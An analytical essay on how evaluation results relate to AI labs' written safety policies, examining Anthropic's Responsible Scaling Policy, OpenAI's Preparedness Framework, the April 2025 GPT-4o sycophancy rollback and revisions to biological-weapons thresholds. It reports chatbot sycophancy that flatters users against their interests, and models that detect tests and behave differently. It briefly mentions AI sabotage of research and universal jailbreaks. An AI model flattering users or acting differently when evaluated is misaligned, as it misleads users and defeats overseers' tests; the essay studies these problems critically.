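# Whether evaluation results can legitimately revise an AI lab's written safety policies

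## What safety frameworks and evaluations are, and how a result can change a rule

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states what it will do if one of its models becomes able to cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Both companies run evaluations to find out whether a model can cause such harm. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a content filter or a limit on who has access.

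In the simplest case, a company writes a rule, runs a test, and does what the rule prescribes. Sometimes the result also shows the company that it wrote the rule badly. A result can also serve as a reason to read an unclear rule one way rather than another, or to set a rule aside for a model that is ready to ship. Because the same company writes the rule, runs the test and sells the model, it matters which of these is happening and whether it is legitimate.

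### The if-then idea

Developers writing a policy in 2023 could not know what models would be able to do in 2026, so in their safety frameworks they make conditional promises. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will have stronger safeguards in place or will stop. Anthropic published the first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) in September 2023, and a later version (Anthropic, 2025) credits the general approach to METR, an AI safety non-profit. More frameworks followed the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed those of twelve developers.

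Stelling and colleagues describe the if-then link as a pair of measurements, one of risk and one of control. When the risk measurement reaches its threshold, the control measurement must reach its own, and if it cannot, the developer should pause. They scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework (Anthropic's) scored 34% and the median was 18%. They concede that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Their complaint about vague phrases such as "may consider" is more relevant to test results, because a result cannot conflict with a rule that requires nothing definite. Such phrases also leave outsiders unable to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

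The conditional form has since appeared in proposals for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to show adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a limit. The proposal also allows the limits to be revised as confidence in safety techniques grows.

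### What a framework contains

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. One of its thresholds, CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. An appendix describes how Anthropic assesses this help. It compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have money and up to a year but no special expertise. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

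A model that crossed CBRN-3 needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which guard against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If Anthropic could not put these safeguards in place at once, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model from use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in operations. For a High model, the framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment (the risk that the model causes harm on its own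 account) before large-scale use inside the company. Critical covers qualitatively new dangers and also requires safeguards during development.

Frameworks also specify who can clear a model and who can change the policy. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer determined whether a model was far enough below a threshold. They shared that decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, before going ahead. To change the policy, the same two people proposed a revision, the board approved it in consultation with the Trust, and the company published the new text before it took effect. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Proposed amendments follow the same process.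 So two people at Anthropic could clear a model but needed the board's approval to change the policy, whereas OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate can do both unless the board intervenes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, keeps a close variant of CBRN-3 but now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic no longer promises to follow on its own. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) addressed new legal requirements in a separate document and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the framework too, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

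### How an evaluation produces a result

An evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how. Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so testers choose tasks that stand in for it, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice network. They then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. OpenAI tests a variant of the model that rarely refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. For its automated tests, it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. If doubt remains, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators. The final determination is based on all the evidence, including doubts about the tests.

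A result is therefore a score plus a judgement about what the score means. Before the test, a developer can write down what a score will mean, but not the whole judgement. Anthropic stopped doing even that in October 2024, when it gave up specifying its evaluations in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It asked instead for a written case that the model was far enough from the threshold. That is scientifically reasonable, but it weakens the rule, because the less a company fixes before the test, the harder it is to say afterwards that the result required a particular step.

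An evaluation can rule a capability in, by showing that a model has crossed the threshold, or rule it out, by showing that it has not. One convincing demonstration can rule a capability in. If a model breaks into a well-defended network unaided, it has that ability, and the remaining dispute is whether the task resembles the real danger closely enough. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly and a patient attacker would do better. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaved differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

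For these reasons, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's public version log that some of its evaluations in the RSP's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

Safety frameworks need a rule for cases where the developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Applying a threshold's safeguards because the developer cannot rule out a crossing is called precautionary activation. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires less. If a model's automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group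 may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend nothing further.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* placed the model over the threshold. Anthropic had met a similar difficulty in February 2026 with its threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

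### Four ways a result can meet a rule

Suppose a developer has a rule that it will not release a model that can break into reasonably hardened networks without human help until the model's misuse filters have passed an outside test. Before testing a model called Heron, the developer decides that breaking into six of ten practice networks will count as having this ability, and Heron then breaks into seven.

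The result can trigger the consequence that the rule prescribes, leaving the rule's text unchanged. The developer treats the threshold as crossed, holds Heron back, and releases it once its filters pass the test. OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical is a real result of this kind. The consequence can also affect more than public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can advance from each stage of research and deployment to the next.

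But suppose all seven networks that Heron entered were unattended, while the three that kept it out had staff watching for intruders. The people who wrote the rule never considered whether an unattended network counts as "reasonably hardened". Someone at the company must now decide, knowing the consequences of each reading. Real frameworks leave plenty of room for such decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague". Under version 2.2 of the RSP, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolved unintended ambiguities, and the company aimed to clarify the text at the next update. Anthropic had already faced an ambiguity in 2024, when it replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy with tests that it thought better, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first.

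A revision changes the written rule that governs future decisions. Suppose the developer discovers that Heron's practice networks all shared a flaw that real companies fixed years ago, so its score of seven out of ten is weak evidence about real attacks. The developer writes a better test into the rule for its next model, but Heron stays under the old rule and still has to wait for its filters. Anthropic made a roughly similar revision in October 2024, when it demoted its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help) to a checkpoint. It had come to believe that the ability, at the level first chosen, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. The change log attributes this to a better understanding of the threat and cites no particular test.

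In an override, the developer leaves the written rule unchanged but departs from it for one model. For example, Heron has crossed the threshold and the rule requires the developer to wait, but the chief executive releases it without working filters because a month's trial with two hundred customers brought no reports of abuse. The trial may be decent evidence, but it is not the evidence the developer said it would act on.

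These categories overlap. If the developer rewrites the test on Monday and clears Heron under the new text on Tuesday, the change is formally a revision but has nearly the same effect as an override. A convenient reading of "reasonably hardened" can have that effect without any amendment. A fair check is to ask which text governs the model being evaluated, and whether the people who chose the wording or the reading already knew if the model would pass.

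### Tightening and loosening

A change tightens a rule if the developer must do more to comply, and loosens it if the developer must do less. A test result can lead to either. If Heron's practice networks had turned out tougher than real ones, the developer would have had reason to tighten the rule by lowering the trigger from six to four. A developer can in principle override a rule in either direction too, but it breaks no promise by withholding a model that the rule would let through. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its RSP that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it.

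Loosening is the harder case to justify. The developer stands to gain from it, so its own reading of the evidence deserves less trust, and if that reading is wrong, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. A mistaken tightening mostly costs delay and lost benefits. Still, a looser rule can be a better one. Anthropic's first RSP called for evaluations every three months, which the company found forced its teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six. (It had also just missed the old deadline by three days, which is the kind of detail that makes an outsider want to see the reasons.)

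People sometimes disagree about whether a revision tightens or loosens a safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, although it had earlier said it would release nothing above "medium risk". According to OpenAI's change log, the company dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had no operational role. The same revision moved persuasion out of the framework and gave AI self-improvement its own category. Whether these changes made the framework tighter or looser can only be judged clause by clause.

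### Permission and legitimacy

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their frameworks as living documents. Anthropic writes that it always intended the RSP to be one, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises further updates as the company learns. A developer that amends such a framework by the stated procedure does not break it by doing so. But a clause allowing updates permits a revision based on a missed sales target as well as one based on excellent evidence, so it cannot show that any given revision is justified. Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs and stated justifications, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakening of commitments.

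Whether a revision, a reading or an override is legitimate comes down to three questions, and the answers can differ.

Judging whether the evidence about Heron is good means asking whether the practice networks resemble real ones, whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the developer would have accepted equally thin evidence for a change that hurt its business.

A legitimate revision needs a sound test, even if the board approves the change. The right people must also make the decision, by a procedure known beforehand. If the framework reserves that decision for the board, a chief executive can't make it, however sound the test is.

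One test of a revision is whether the developer dealt fairly with those who relied on the rule. Employees may have joined because of it, a government may have held off legislating, and a rival may have accepted a similar restraint. A clause calling the policy a living document gives all of them notice that the text can change, but not that it may change without warning or to fit a model already waiting for release. Even if a board followed its full procedure and relied on sound tests, it could still treat a competitor unfairly by loosening the rule the week after the competitor had matched it.

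## GPT-4o in April 2025: user metrics against written rules of behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The rule against flattery comes from the Model Spec, a document OpenAI publishes separately from its safety framework to set out how its models should behave in ordinary use. Flattery is less dangerous than a biological weapon, but the case is useful because OpenAI later explained how it chose between a written rule, favourable test results and the unease of some staff.

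### The rule and the release

The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 11 April was in force at the time and includes a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Sycophancy is flattery or agreement that wins a user's approval at the expense of helping them. Under this section, the model should not change its factual answers to suit the user's opinion, and it should be a "firm sounding board" when a user asks for a critique. In one example, a user shares a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and a reply that only praises the poem breaks the rule.

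A user or developer can switch this rule off, but only with an explicit instruction, such as a request for nothing but praise. OpenAI also admitted in the Spec that its released models did not yet fully follow it. The Spec set a target for behaviour, and OpenAI did not require models to meet it before release.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt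 (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI then published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". It did not mention that anyone inside the company had doubts before the launch. OpenAI disclosed those doubts on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

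### What the tests measured and what the testers noticed

Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of questions to test the model's maths, coding, chat performance and personality. The company treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations. Those that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, which staff called a "vibe check". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of live users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

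The offline scores generally looked good, and the A/B users seemed to like the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff called this candidate HH, and that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not included their work in the launch process. It had also published some prompts for testing whether models follow the Model Spec, alongside *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

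Accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about tone and style, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem as sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal testing record. They still differ on whether staff had only a vague unease, which the company overruled, or had already named the behaviour that the Spec prohibits.

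OpenAI says it asked itself whether subjective impressions alone were enough reason to withhold an update with good test results. It launched the update because the users who tried the model had liked it, and has since called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the subjective "vibe checks". There was some precedent for relying on user preference. In August 2024, OpenAI had released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, while explaining that it was still researching how to measure and describe such changes in behaviour.

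### How approval stood in for honesty

User feedback had also shaped the model in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company then used thumbs ratings again in the A/B test. If users reward flattery, flattering replies score higher in both training and the test, so the A/B test was a poor check on the training.

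An update can score higher in such a test while breaking the rule more often, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company compares an old and a new version of a chatbot over 1,000 conversations each. In 900 of them, people want recipes or help with spreadsheets, and both versions get a thumbs-up 60% of the time, or 540 times. In the other 100, someone shares a plan for a café whose rent exceeds its likely sales. Users give a thumbs-up to 40% of the replies that point out the problem and 80% of those that only praise the plan.

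| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that praise the flawed plan | 10 | 60 |
| Replies that point out the flaw | 90 | 40 |
| Thumbs-up in the café conversations | 44 | 64 |
| Thumbs-up in all 1,000 conversations | 584 | 604 |

The new version scores two percentage points higher, and its entire lead comes from conversations in which it broke the rule. Running the test on a million people would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. To find the problem, the company would have to give both versions the same flawed plans and count how many replies mention the rent.

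Research since the episode suggests that people do sometimes approve of chatbot behaviour that is against their interests. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and their colleagues ran experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A single exchange with a sycophantic model reduced people's willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict by up to 28%, yet users preferred the sycophantic models, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Making the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference, as reported in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026). A company that responded to its testers by changing only the tone might therefore have left most of the harm in place.

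Changing a model's tone can also make its answers less accurate. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute trained five models to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve factual accuracy. The warmer models were 60% more likely than the originals to give a wrong answer, according to *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors* in The Indian Express.

User ratings are probably not the only cause, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that sycophancy rises overall from the first stage of training to the last in each of several families of open models. Some forms, including excessive validation, jump at supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. Dropping the thumbs-up signal would therefore not guarantee an honest model, so developers need to measure sycophancy directly, whatever they think causes it.

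### The case for trusting the numbers

OpenAI's decision was more defensible at the time than it looks now. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the company checks hundreds of signals before a release. Models often behave oddly during development, and testers can convince themselves that a model is good or bad. A handful of specialists is also a poor sample of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. If any tester's unease could stop a release, staff could block an update just because it departed from a style they had helped create.

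Users' choices are evidence too. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Some of the demand for a friendly chatbot is reasonable. Julia Freeland Fisher of the Clayton Christensen Institute, quoted in Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), was not surprised that people at constant risk of being judged online want some psychological safety with a bot. Users' complaints also helped expose HH in a weekend, after testers' doubts had failed to stop it.

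People are better judges of whether they enjoyed an answer than of whether it was honest. A café owner who doesn't know that the rent is too high can't mark a reply down for leaving it out. How often people return is even weaker evidence. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that returning users show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Yet when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it makes daily return a doubtful measure of benefit.

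OpenAI could also have delayed the update and written a rough test for flattery to check whether the testers' unease was justified. That would have been better than either trusting the testers or ignoring them. ChatGPT already had a working model, so a short delay would have done little harm.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether sycophancy fell

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality issues as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to let volunteers test some updates early, and promised to publish known limitations with each update. Finally, it committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative warnings "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". OpenAI did not specify how strong a qualitative warning must be to block a launch,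 so it is unclear how much this commitment would change its decisions.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to a version from late March, known as GG, that was also sycophantic. Altman publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding.

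GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and in its system card (the safety report published with a model) OpenAI claimed significant advances in minimising sycophancy. According to the card, as quoted in the commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, so OpenAI was now using live traffic to measure the sycophancy it had previously missed. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice.

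OpenAI has also begun to test adherence to the Model Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The scores are weak evidence about sycophancy in particular, because each part has fewer than three prompts on average. The older models were also tested against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them.

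Some outside evidence also indicates that OpenAI's models have improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites researchers at City University of New York and King's College London, who found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit lab Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested across the industry was sycophantic, with a slight upward trend since 2024 that was not statistically significant. OpenAI measures its large percentage reductions against GPT-4o, which was a bad baseline.

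*FIGS* (2026), a benchmark built on longer conversations, found eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, "often sycophantic but rarely cold". Of the failures it cites, 94% came after the first reply, so a test of single answers would miss them. Instructing the models to prioritise accuracy made all of them less sycophantic, but also colder towards people who deserved some support. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on those cases rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Users had complained of coldness when GPT-5 was released, and commercial pressure returned with those complaints. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

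### An override in effect

OpenAI never formally changed the rule against sycophancy. Its release notes list several amendments to the Model Spec up to August 2026, and none announces a weaker rule. Some later additions are stricter. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to support users' ties to other people, and made this a rule that neither users nor developers can override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) still lists avoiding sycophancy among the Spec's defaults.

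Of the four ways a result can relate to a rule, the April launch is closest to an override, because OpenAI kept the rule but released a model that broke it, relying on results that measured something else. The Spec did not say what should follow from the test results, and there is no sign that anyone defended the flattery as a better reading of the text. The launch is only a loose fit, since the people who approved HH may not have realised that their decision involved the rule. The return to GG fits better, because by then the company knew what to look for and kept a sycophantic model for its other abilities.

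OpenAI could legitimately have used the A/B results as evidence for revising the Spec. It now says that when training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. A company that believed more praise was better for its users could propose a weaker rule, cite their preferences as evidence, and publish the new text for criticism. But thumbs-up ratings are not the explicit instruction that the Spec requires, and only some users gave them, though the change reached everyone.

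## Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons thresholds, 2025–2026

OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o did not measure the behaviour that its rule prohibited. Anthropic's tests for biological and chemical weapons do measure the ability its rules cover, but the results have often left it unclear whether a model has that ability. In 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards because of that doubt, and in 2026 it cited the same kind of doubt as a reason to rewrite its policy. It also reworded two of these rules shortly before launching models that they covered.

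### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, its first model to have them, although it had not shown that the model crossed CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make and use weapons. Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial, in which participants with the model's help did 2.53 times as well as those without it. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, Anthropic considered that low enough to keep the risk acceptable but was "unable to rule out ASL-3". A similar trial of Meta's Llama 3 had found no significant uplift for people with little or moderate skill.

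Claude Opus 4 received stronger safeguards because version 2.2 of the RSP called for activating them as a precaution when Anthropic could not rule out the risk. If the policy had required proof of danger, the same result of 2.53 would have left the model under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic had warned in a footnote that it might spend a substantial period unable to rule out the risk from models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. It could therefore respond to the result by applying the policy as written.

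The same burden of proof was more awkward at the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Before launching Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show that the model was far enough below CBRN-4. If it could not, the model would have needed ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet specified. In March 2025 it had dropped an earlier commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level before building models at the level below, because it thought that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. A company in that position has a strong incentive to conclude that its model is below the higher threshold, whereas it can still launch if it is unsure about the lower one.

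Anthropic also failed to apply the new safeguards everywhere. These safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 and said it had fixed it. According to a news summary carried by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic had found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

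### The security amendment of 14 May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against theft of model weights also covered theft by its own staff. Eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed that requirement. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as those who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The employees excluded were those best placed to steal the weights. The standard still covered the rest of the staff.

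Anthropic gave its reason in the changelog. The danger behind CBRN-3 is that large numbers of people get access to a model without safeguards, and the company thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. Because few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic thought those employees added little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to a threshold for automating AI research, but Anthropic's main worry there was AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which does not depend on theft.

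The argument about numbers fails if even one thief publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable computers could then run the model without Anthropic's filters. Anthropic could reply that an employee who stole something so valuable would be more likely to sell it quietly than to give it away, which may be right but is a guess about motives.

The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic made the amendment just over a week before the launch, when it must have known roughly which security controls it would have in place. It described the amendment as a minor revision and cited a better account of the threat, but no evaluation. It gave no indication in the changelog of whether its controls would have satisfied the earlier wording. If they would not have, Anthropic removed a requirement just before it would have had to meet it, which had nearly the same effect as an override. Otherwise, the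 amendment was housekeeping. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two happened, though Anthropic could easily have explained this in a sentence.

### The zone of ambiguity

In its February 2026 post introducing version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had become much more capable and now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

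Quick biology tests were useful while models scored badly on them, because a model that lacked the basic knowledge was unlikely to give much practical help. Once models had the knowledge, the open question was whether a person could use it at a laboratory bench. A written test can't answer that, just as a driving theory exam can't show whether a learner can drive.

Slower studies address the real question more directly, but they go out of date. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial but described the results as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

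The ambiguity did limited harm to the safeguards themselves, since Anthropic kept ASL-3 in place and found it manageable. The company was more troubled by how the ambiguity weakened its case to others. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rival developers to act, but being unable to rule out a crossing was not very persuasive. Anthropic gave this as one of three reasons for restructuring the policy, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest security requirements alone. In the same revision, it withdrew its commitment to pause.

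An inconclusive evaluation result can show that a threshold is badly designed, because nobody can tell when a model has reached it. That supports writing a clearer threshold or paying for better tests, but not asking less of the developer, since the danger it can't measure may be just as large as before. Version 2.2 was consistent with this because it counted uncertainty against release. In version 3.4, Anthropic instead commits to discussing in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. A company can honestly say it doesn't believe it has crossed one even when it can't show that it hasn't.

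### A randomised trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) is an unusually direct test of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants then attempted a series of real laboratory tasks chosen to stand in for the skills a weapons-maker would need. The main measure was completion of the core set of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved.

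The AI group's slightly lower success rate is weak evidence that AI made no difference or did harm. Four of the 77 people in the AI group finished, compared with five of the 76 in the other group, so one more success with AI would have made the rates nearly equal. A standard sample-size calculation shows that if AI doubled the success rate from 6.6%, researchers would need about 640 participants, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

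The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled those results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74, which would mean AI made success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62. The 2.53 that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 also falls inside that interval, although the two trials used different tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

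The headline result is weak support for relaxing the biological safeguards, and the 1.4 is weak support for tightening them. The trial gives some reassurance about the models it used, since most novices failed with or without them. But it doesn't rule out a large benefit, which a developer would have to do to justify removing safeguards under a rule like version 2.2.

Another limitation is that participants used models from mid-2025, roughly the generation of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had reached Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the results appeared. A null result with a weaker model does not show that a stronger one would also provide no uplift. A finding of large uplift would have applied fairly well to newer models, because they are rarely worse at explaining things. The trial also ran for a single summer, whereas Anthropic defined CBRN-3 around attackers with money and up to a year.

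### New wording for novel weapons

In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced its CBRN thresholds with two that cover only chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and resembles CBRN-3, except that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company committed to keeping at least ASL-3 protections at these thresholds whatever its competitors do.

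Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, contains the previous wording. The two versions of CB-2 differ in three main ways.

| | CB-2 before 26 May 2026 | CB-2 from version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Help the model must give | Significant help to threat actors in making or obtaining weapons and using them | Enough to substitute for scarce experts, from design through to deployment |
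| Who receives the help | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Scale of possible damage | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Under the new text, a model meets the threshold only if it lets a team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means with only the best AI models of 2023, so a model can meet the threshold even if competing models already offer the same help.

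In the changelog, Anthropic says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the change a clarification, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the AI commentator thezvi objects to that word and regards the new threshold as strictly harder to reach, and therefore another weakening of the policy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* likewise calls the change a revision that raises the bar. It also questions Anthropic's decision to rely on a comparison with Mythos instead of new evaluations, since Opus 4.8 outscored Mythos on two of the biological tests in the card.

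The critics are right that this was a revision, since a model could meet one version of the threshold and not the other. "Strictly harder" is an overstatement, because the new version requires a smaller scale of damage. A model that could replace the specialists behind a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold and might not have crossed the old one. For most models, though, the requirement to replace experts will matter far more, so in practice the change loosened the rule.

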